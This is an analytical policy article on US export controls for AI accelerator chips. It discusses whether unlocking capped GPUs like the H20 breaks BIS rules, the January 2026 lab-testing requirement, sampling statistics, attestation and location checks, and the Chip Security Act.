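BIS does not appear to have brought a public case over an unlocked AI chip, so the legal position has to be inferred from general export rules. Those rules mostly cover moving or transferring an item, not modifying it. BIS requires a licence for exports from the United States, reexports between foreign countries and transfers within China. A transfer within a country is a change in who uses the item or what they use it for.

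Under the foreign direct product rule, BIS can also regulate chips that never enter the United States, including those made for Nvidia in Taiwan. The rule covers certain foreign-made goods produced with US technology, software or equipment.

A vendor doesn't need a licence under 3A090 to sell a part that falls outside that entry. This is settled, although other restrictions may apply to the customer or the intended use. If a customer later unlocks the part, that wouldn't by itself make the original sale illegal.

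The legal position changes if the vendor is involved in a plan to lift the cap. US rules forbid evasion and helping someone else commit a violation, and they treat awareness that something is highly probable as knowledge of it. A vendor that deliberately left a cap weak and told customers how to lift it would be at serious legal risk. It is less clear what happens if the vendor merely learns of a flaw and keeps selling. The datasheet figures would be unchanged, so BIS might have to send the vendor an individual notice to stop further shipments.

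A vendor could also release unlocking software by mistake. Entry 3D001 controls software specially designed for the "development" or "production" of 3A090 chips, and removing a limit from a finished chip may count as neither. However, BIS has said in guidance on a separate rule that upgrading a chipmaking machine already installed in a Chinese factory counts as "development". BIS might extend that reasoning to firmware that raises a chip above a threshold.

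The reasoning fits a finished chip less well, because the regulations define development as "all stages prior to serial production". If BIS did treat such firmware as controlled, an accidental violation could still lead to civil penalties, which don't require intent. For each violation, these can reach $300,000, adjusted for inflation, or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is greater. Criminal penalties require a wilful violation.

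An independent supplier of an unlocking tool would face the same uncertainty about 3D001. Another entry, 5A004.b, covers tools that get past a device's authorisation controls, but only when they do so to extract data. BIS also excludes tools that are specially designed for, and limited to, "jail-breaking or rooting" (removing a manufacturer's software restrictions from a device). A tool that only unlocked SMs would probably fall outside 5A004.b.

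US export regulations generally don't apply to information and software that anyone can obtain freely, so they probably don't cover Kate's article or the forum posts about the mining card. A company that privately sold an unlocking service to a Chinese data centre could not use that exclusion. But BIS could accuse the company of helping with a violation only if the customer's conduct was a violation, which is doubtful.

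A Chinese company that unlocks its own cards and keeps using them for the same work has not exported or reexported anything. It probably hasn't made a transfer either, since neither the user nor the use has changed. Unlocking the cards may therefore require no licence, even though it defeats the purpose of the threshold. This is an inference from the definitions, and BIS might argue that training a much larger model is a new use.

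The answer would be clearer if the chip had reached China under a licence. BIS can attach conditions to a licence, and breaking one is a violation, so it could prohibit modifying the chip. Such a condition would not cover chips that need no licence. BIS could also put the owner on the Entity List, which restricts a company's access to US goods. That may be a more realistic threat than a fine for a company with no US presence.

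A reseller's sale of an unlocked card to another Chinese company is a transfer, and shipping the card to a third country is a reexport. Either would need a licence if the card now fell under 3A090 and the entry restricted the destination. But the rule uses the highest performance the manufacturer claims, and Nvidia's documents would still give a TPP of 2,368 for an unlocked H20.

BIS would probably argue that a chip's proven speed should count for more than an old brochure, or that whoever modified the chip has become its manufacturer. That argument would be easier to make if a reseller had advertised the higher speed. Still, neither point is explicit in the rule's text.

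The law is much firmer when the original export was illegal. General Prohibition 10 bars people from knowingly dealing in or servicing items involved in a violation. BIS interprets servicing broadly, and for a related licence exception the term includes inspection, testing and reconditioning. A workshop that knowingly repairs smuggled H100s therefore faces a clearer legal risk than one that unlocks lawfully sold H20s, even if both supply similar amounts of computing power.

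### Designing a chip to fit the threshold

Vendors argue that a numerical limit tells them what they may sell. Nvidia made this point about the 2022 rule with the phrase "clear test". A new chip takes years to plan, and a company can't plan one if officials may treat an attempt to comply as misconduct. BIS itself wrote in 2023 that compliance programmes "are designed to follow the rules as they are written", though it was explaining why such programmes could not replace regulation.

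A commenter told BIS that companies often invest revenue from China in research and development, which helps them stay ahead of foreign competitors. BIS agreed that trade with China was important but gave priority to national security.

Critics focus on what the buyer receives, and the A800 met the limit while losing little training performance. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, notes that in 2023 BIS removed the parameter Nvidia had designed its chips for China around. That December, Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo warned companies that if they redesigned a chip around a threshold and it still enabled AI work in China, she would control it the next day.

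Vendors have the better legal argument about past sales, since BIS does not appear to have accused Nvidia of breaking the 2022 rule with the A800. But critics are right that meeting one version of a threshold does not entitle a vendor to keep selling the product once the threshold changes.

Most of this argument is about what chips can do as sold. When BIS wrote in 2023 that it wanted to prevent "technical workarounds", it meant buying large numbers of smaller chips, not unlocking capped ones. The official objections to the H20 likewise concerned the memory and links that Nvidia had left at full speed. No public BIS document seems to cite disabled capability as a reason for restricting a chip that meets the limits.

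One compromise could be a rule like the one for frequency changers, under which vendors would keep a numerical limit but a cap would count only if the owner couldn't easily remove it. Vendors could still sell flawed dies as cheaper products, which would be difficult if every disabled SM counted. But they would have to disclose how their caps work, and BIS would need engineers who could judge whether the explanations were true.

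## How a regulator can check a cap

BIS takes the performance of most compliant parts from the vendor's own documents. Since January 2026, it has also required independent laboratory tests for some more powerful chips that need a licence. A lab can confirm that a chip is no faster than its datasheet rating, but determining whether someone could make it faster later takes different evidence.

### The January 2026 rule

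Before 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) presumed that it would deny a licence to export a data-centre chip in 3A090.a to China. Its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced that presumption with case-by-case review for chips with a total processing performance (TPP) below 21,000 and total memory bandwidth below 6,500 GB/s.

BIS gives two examples, Nvidia's H200 and AMD's MI325X. The H200 has the same die and compute as the H100 but faster memory. Its TPP is about 15,800 and its memory bandwidth is 4,800 GB/s. The MI325X has a TPP of about 20,900 and a bandwidth of 6,000 GB/s, so BIS probably set the limits with AMD's chip in mind.

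Before each shipment leaves the United States, a laboratory must confirm that four figures are at or below those in the licence application:

- TPP
- total memory bandwidth, including memory in the package and on the board
- interconnect bandwidth, counting both directions over all the chip's inputs and outputs
- the capacity of the memory in the package

The lab can choose a representative sample from a batch rather than test every chip, and the rule sets no minimum sample size. The lab must have its headquarters in the United States, do the testing there, and have no financial stake in the exporter or the buyer. The exporter still chooses the lab, pays it and passes its certificate to BIS. That gives the lab some reason to keep the exporter happy, although BIS can disqualify a lab at any time and for any reason.

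The exporter must also tell the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) the chip's peak power consumption and explain any change in its specifications since launch. The BIS press release *Department of Commerce Revises License Review Policy for Semiconductors Exported to China* (2026) describes the tests as verifying "performance and security", but the rule doesn't list any security features for the lab to test.

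The chip must already be on sale in the United States. Willkie Farr & Gallagher's *BIS Paves the Way for Chip Exports to China* (2026) gives the cut-off date as 13 January 2026. Morgan Lewis' *BIS Revises Export Review Policy for Advanced AI Chips* (2026) interprets the condition as excluding designs made only for export. BIS states the condition in its summary, but the binding text applies it through a quota. A chip model's total TPP exported to China and Macau can't exceed 50% of its total TPP shipped to US customers, so a chip never sold in the United States has a quota of zero.

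The rule therefore excludes chips like the H20. It also doesn't require tests for parts that need no licence, such as the RTX 5090D and, reportedly, the RTX Pro 5500.

### Licences and shipments since January

Very few chips went through the new process at first. In early February, Nvidia had not accepted the proposed customer-screening terms for a sale to ByteDance, according to a Reuters report relayed by Bloomberg (*Nvidia Chip Sale to ByteDance Subject to US Govt Conditions*, 2026). On 24 February, a Commerce Department official told Congress that Nvidia had not yet sold any H200s to China (Bloomberg, *Nvidia Has Sold Zero H200s to China, Top US Export Enforcer Says*, 2026). The next day, Nvidia disclosed a licence to export a small number there, subject to inspection in the United States and a 25% duty (Bloomberg, *Nvidia Gets US License for Small Amount of H200 Exports to China*, 2026).

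In July, BIS head Jeffrey Kessler still described exports as "minimal" (AsiaOne, *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips*, 2026). ByteDance and Tencent received limited deliveries in August (James, *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*, 2026).

Sales then grew quickly, but in November Nvidia said it was no longer shipping licensed chips of the H200's generation to China, after selling $2.4 billion worth in the latest quarter (Betz, 2026, *Nvidia halts China AI chip shipments despite US approval*). It gave no reason (The Express Tribune, 2026, *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China*). Beijing's own import approvals may be part of the explanation, since H200s had been piling up in Hong Kong while China held them back (Stanciuc, 2026, *Nvidia H200 sales to China were fast-tracked by a top US official*).

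At $30,000 per chip, $2.4 billion would buy about 80,000 chips. News outlets have covered the licences and sales much more closely than the lab results, so it's hard for outsiders to judge how thorough the tests have been. There may also have been pressure to move quickly. Stanciuc cites a report by The Information that Kessler pushed BIS staff to speed up H200 approvals, in some cases over other agencies' objections.

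The main published criticism is about the promises attached to the sale, not the accuracy of the tests. *New BIS Licensing Policy for H200s*, from the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, argues that BIS can't verify an exporter's claim that sales to China won't delay US orders, and that BIS has almost no leverage over the buyer once the chips arrive. BIS could refuse future licences, but a company that has just bought hundreds of thousands of chips may not need more.

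IAPS says another purpose of the tests is to let the government collect its 25% charge as an import tariff rather than an export fee. Factories outside the United States make these chips, so they must be imported before a US lab can test them.

The criticism of leverage also applies to caps. Even if a licence forbade the buyer to modify the chips, BIS would still need a way to check whether the buyer had.

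### How many chips to test

Suppose 1% of the chips in a large batch are faster than the exporter declared. Each randomly chosen chip then has a 99% chance of being compliant, and the chance of finding at least one bad chip in a sample of n is:

1 − 0.99^n

With 300 chips, this is 1 − 0.049, or about 95%. The required sample depends heavily on how rare the bad chips are:

| Share of bad chips | Sample needed for a 95% chance of finding one |
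|---|---|
| 10% | 29 |
| 5% | 59 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |

The size of the batch hardly matters unless the batch is small. A sample of 300 chips works about as well for a batch of 80,000 as for one of 10,000. But even if all 300 comply, a batch of 80,000 could plausibly still contain up to about 800 chips that don't.

The calculation assumes that the lab picks chips at random and that its test always catches a bad one. If the exporter sets aside a tray of chips for testing, the sample isn't random and the 95% figure doesn't apply.

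Testing a sample of chips is good for catching differences between them, such as a few H100s mixed into a shipment of slower parts, or a production mistake like the one that left some RTX 50 cards with too few ROPs. But chips of the same model usually share any weakness in their cap. If an owner can remove a firmware limit from one RTX 5090D, the same method will probably work on the rest. A close study of one card might reveal this weakness, but testing the speed of 300 would not.

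### What a performance test can miss

A lab can estimate TPP by timing large matrix multiplications in each number format, but the result will be too low because TPP is a theoretical peak that real programs don't reach. In Shen's experiment, the capped RTX 2080 Ti reached 83% of its rated speed. Suppose a vendor declares a TPP of 4,750 for a chip whose true peak is 5,700. A test program that reached 83% of the peak would measure about 4,700, and the false declaration would pass.

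The lab can reduce this error by timing individual instructions on one SM, then multiplying by the number of SMs and the clock speed. It could also compare the chip with an uncapped product that uses the same die.

A vendor could in principle cheat by making the driver recognise the test and slow the chip down, much as Volkswagen's diesel cars changed their behaviour during emissions tests. Nvidia's mining limit showed that a driver can recognise a particular calculation. There's no evidence that Nvidia has cheated on an export test in this way, but the lab should write its own programs and vary them. Morgan Lewis suggests that exporters consider trial sessions with a lab to sort out technical problems. That is sensible for a new procedure, though it would also let a dishonest exporter see the test in advance.

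Even a perfect speed test measures only how fast a chip runs in its current configuration. An H20 would get the same result whether fuses or firmware slowed its tensor cores, but a buyer's chance of speeding it up could differ greatly between the two.

A capped chip's measured performance can be far below what the chip can do once modified. In 2021, a lab testing Nvidia's CMP 170HX mining card would have correctly measured a TPP of about 800, roughly a seventh of what Kate's modifications later made possible.

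The gap matters much less for the H200. It has 132 of its die's 144 SMs enabled, and with all 144 its TPP would be about 17,300, still well below the 21,000 limit. AMD enables 304 of the MI325X's 320 processing cores, and enabling all 320 would raise its TPP to about 22,000, only 5% over the limit. A speed test is therefore a reasonable check for the chips BIS had in mind in January, but it would be a poor one for the H20, whose die could reach more than seven times its TPP as sold.

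A capped card may draw far less than its rated power, as the mining card did, so low power draw can hint at dormant capability. BIS already asks for peak power, and it could ask exporters to explain a large gap between the power a card can draw and the power it actually draws. A gap alone would be weak evidence, since vendors often reuse a board or cooler.

### Other kinds of evidence

BIS could combine the speed test with four other checks:

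| Check | What it reveals | Cost | Whom BIS must trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vendor's design and fuse records | What is on the die, what is off and what keeps it off | Low for BIS, but the vendor must share trade secrets | The vendor |
| Unit counts and device identity | Which units are on | Minutes per chip | The vendor's software, and whoever controls the computer |
| Die imaging | Which circuits exist, whether on or off | High, but mostly once per design | The lab |
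| Remote attestation | Which firmware and settings the chip reports | Low per chip once the vendor has built it in | The vendor's keys and the chip's own security |

A regulator could answer most of the open questions about the H20 from Nvidia's records. The design files would show whether fuses or firmware set the tensor rate. Wafer sort results would show how many of the 66 idle SMs work. Nvidia probably has all this information already, so the main obstacle is confidentiality.

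Records can be wrong, as Intel's statement about AVX-512 was. BIS could reduce this risk by choosing a few finished chips at random and having Nvidia read out their fuses in front of a government engineer. It could also offer outside researchers a prize for breaking the cap before sales begin, as Raspberry Pi did for the RP2350. A successful attack would show that the cap can be broken before thousands of chips had left the country, although a failed attack wouldn't prove that the cap is secure.

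Unit counts are the easiest evidence to collect. The driver can report the device ID, the memory size and the number of active SMs, though this count leaves out disabled units. These readings would quickly expose an H100 in a shipment of H20s, unless someone had altered the software to misreport them. A timing test would help detect such tampering, because an H100's 132 working SMs finish a large job much sooner than an H20's 78.

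**Die imaging** shows the disabled units as well as the active ones. On most large GPUs the back of the die faces upward, and silicon is partly transparent to infrared light. A lab can remove the cooler, thin the silicon if necessary, and photograph the repeated blocks underneath in infrared. To see finer detail, it has to strip the chip layer by layer, which destroys it, and use an electron microscope.

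Dies made from the same masks have the same circuits, so a lab needs to image only a few chips per design. Counting the SMs in the image gives a rough ceiling on performance. The image also gives the die area, which BIS needs to calculate performance density.

An infrared picture can't show whether an SM is on, because a healthy SM looks the same either way. Reading the fuses physically is much harder, as IOActive's work on the RP2350 showed.

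In **remote attestation**, a chip signs a report of its firmware and settings. The verifier, either BIS or a company acting for it, would send the chip a random number to prevent the owner from replaying an old report. The chip would combine this number with hashes of its firmware and settings, then sign the result with a secret key stored on the die. The verifier would then check the signature and compare the hashes with a list of approved versions. Nvidia has offered remote attestation on data-centre GPUs since the H100, so that customers can check a rented machine before trusting it with private data.

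Attestation is good evidence of which files a chip loaded, but weaker evidence of how the chip is running. A signed report could reveal that someone had replaced a card's firmware with a version that lacks the cap, but not that the approved firmware has a flaw. Pry's attack on the mining card exploited firmware that Nvidia had signed, so the hash could have matched the approved version even though the limits were gone. A chip that had misread its fuses might also sign the wrong settings.

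The best combination depends on how the vendor made the cap:

| Type of cap | Most useful evidence | What stays uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Disabled cores on a full-size die | Fuse and wafer-sort records, checked on sample chips | Whether an attacker can get around the fuses |
| Cut links or memory channels | Fuse records, with X-rays of the package and board for missing wires | Whether the GPU would accept the missing links or memory |
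| Firmware and driver limits | Vendor's description of the limit, plus attestation | Flaws in signed firmware |
| Smaller or separate design | Die imaging | Spare cores and overclocking |

A cap is easiest to verify when the chip has a smaller design, because a lab can see that the circuits aren't there without relying on the vendor. Firmware limits are the weakest caps and the hardest to verify, because BIS would have to check the firmware again after every update and rely most on the vendor's word.

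### Checking chips already sold

Inspectors can visit a data centre and count its chips, but an unlocked H20 looks like any other H20, so they would need to test a sample of cards. If the owner had unlocked a tenth of them, testing 29 at random would give a 95% chance of finding at least one unlocked card.

Getting access to the site is the larger problem. US officials need the Chinese government's cooperation to visit a site in China, and a company that bought chips without a licence hasn't agreed to any licence conditions. Even finding the buyer can be difficult. Tom's Hardware's *Two Chinese companies cleared to buy banned Nvidia AI chips* describes an investigation that found empty offices and unknown addresses for two approved buyers.

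With enough warning, an owner who had unlocked cards in software could also hide the evidence by reloading the original files before the visit. Kate's method is harder to conceal because the extra fuses stay blown, but the inspector would need a way to read them.

Regulators can find leads remotely in public benchmark results. For example, a Geekbench entry showing an H20 with 120 SMs would be worth investigating, though it could be fake or come from a misidentified H100.

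Published training figures can help too. DeepSeek reported that it trained V3 on 14.8 trillion tokens, using 37 billion parameters for each token, in about 2.66 million GPU-hours. With the usual estimate of six operations per parameter per token:

6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion ≈ 3.3 × 10^24 operations

That works out to about 340 trillion operations per second for each GPU. An H800 can easily do this, since its 8-bit peak is almost 2,000 trillion. An H20's 8-bit peak is 296 trillion, so if DeepSeek had reported the same hours on H20s, either the figures or the reported chip model would have been wrong. The method can detect only large differences, and a company can evade it by publishing less information.

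Nvidia can collect some evidence of its own. If a customer returned a modified card for repair, Nvidia could compare the card's fuses with the factory record, but an owner who had unlocked thousands of cards would be unlikely to send one back. Nvidia could also look for customers who stop downloading updates, but that is a weak signal because honest operators often do the same.

### What location checks would detect

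Congress is considering the Chip Security Act, which would require exporters to help verify where advanced chips are. Its sponsors mainly want to stop smuggling. Jensen Huang told the Senate Banking Committee on 3 December 2026 that he believed people were smuggling computers with Nvidia chips (Mollman 2026, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*).

The bill leaves the choice of method to the Commerce Department. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) lists facility inspections, company attestations and location signals from the chip. (A company attestation is a statement by the company, not a signed report from the chip.)

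A regulator can check a chip's location by measuring how quickly it answers a signed message from a server at a known place. Signals travel through optical fibre at about 200 kilometres per millisecond. If the reply takes 10 milliseconds, the signal can have travelled at most 1,000 kilometres each way through fibre, so the chip must be within that distance of the server. An owner can make the chip seem farther away by delaying the reply, but can't make it seem closer without a faster connection or a copy of the chip's key.

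A location check could reveal that a chip sold to a company in Malaysia had moved to Beijing, but not that a company in Beijing had unlocked an H20 it bought legally, because the card would still be where it should be. The bill might not cover such cards. As introduced in May 2025, it applied to chips in 3A090 and a few related entries, and most compliant parts fall outside them.

If the government asked for more information, a chip that can sign a reply about its location could also sign a report of its firmware version and number of active streaming multiprocessors (SMs). Checking caps this way would catch careless modifications, though someone who had taken control of the firmware might be able to falsify the report.

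Inspections have a simpler weakness, which is that owners can move hardware before a predictable visit. Rehman (2026) makes this point in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* about the version that the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed in March 2026, which calls for "periodic" audits. Rehman, who disclaims any legal expertise, argues for random or short-notice inspections. The problem is worse for software caps, which an owner may be able to restore without moving anything. The same version gives the Commerce Department up to a year after enactment to impose the requirement.

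The bill had not become law as of 5 December 2026. It is one of three chip-security bills that lawmakers may add to the annual defence bill. The full House and the Senate Armed Services Committee had each passed a version of the defence bill by mid-October, according to *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate* (Cooper and Burke, 2026). On 3 December, Senate Banking Committee chairman Tim Scott backed adding a group of chip measures, according to *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (Political Wire, 2026), which cites Politico. The item doesn't name the Chip Security Act. Rehman expected the final text in December.

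### Objections from Nvidia and China

In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, which includes Nvidia, called the bill's tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But according to Newsroom America, relaying MIT Technology Review, Representative Bill Foster, a co-sponsor, said Nvidia's representatives told him in technical discussions that "of course we can do this", though never in writing. Nvidia did not respond to requests for comment.

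Nvidia already sells part of what a location check would need. In December 2025 it announced Fleet Intelligence, a tool that lets customers monitor their chips across data centres and could indicate which country a chip is in (Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Was Feasible, MIT Technology Review Reports* (2026)). Nvidia would not say whether the technology could prevent smuggling, and smugglers would presumably not use the tool if using it were optional.

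In August 2025, Nvidia's chief security officer, David Reber, publicly objected to building a hidden access route or remote "kill switch" into chips, arguing that it would be a permanent weakness for hackers to exploit. He accepted optional software that the owner controls, but not hardware controls that the owner can't remove.

This is a strong argument against remote shutdown, since one stolen key might disable many GPUs. It is weaker against a signed report, which doesn't let anyone stop the chip. A reporting system would still add software that attackers could target, and it would reveal something about the owner's data centre to an outside party.

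China has objected to the same kinds of features. On 31 July 2025 its internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, summoned Nvidia to explain alleged security risks in the H20. The regulator cited calls by US lawmakers for location tracking in exported chips, and claims that Nvidia's tracking and remote-shutdown technology was already mature. Nvidia denied that its chips had backdoors. The regulator published no technical evidence of one, but it can discourage Chinese companies from buying the chips without such evidence.

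Beijing could also forbid data centres from sending signed reports abroad. Location checks would still help find chips smuggled into China, because a chip that was supposed to be in Malaysia would arouse suspicion if it stopped responding. The ban would weaken checks on caps much more, because the compliant chips are in China legally and missing reports would show only that their owners were obeying Chinese law.
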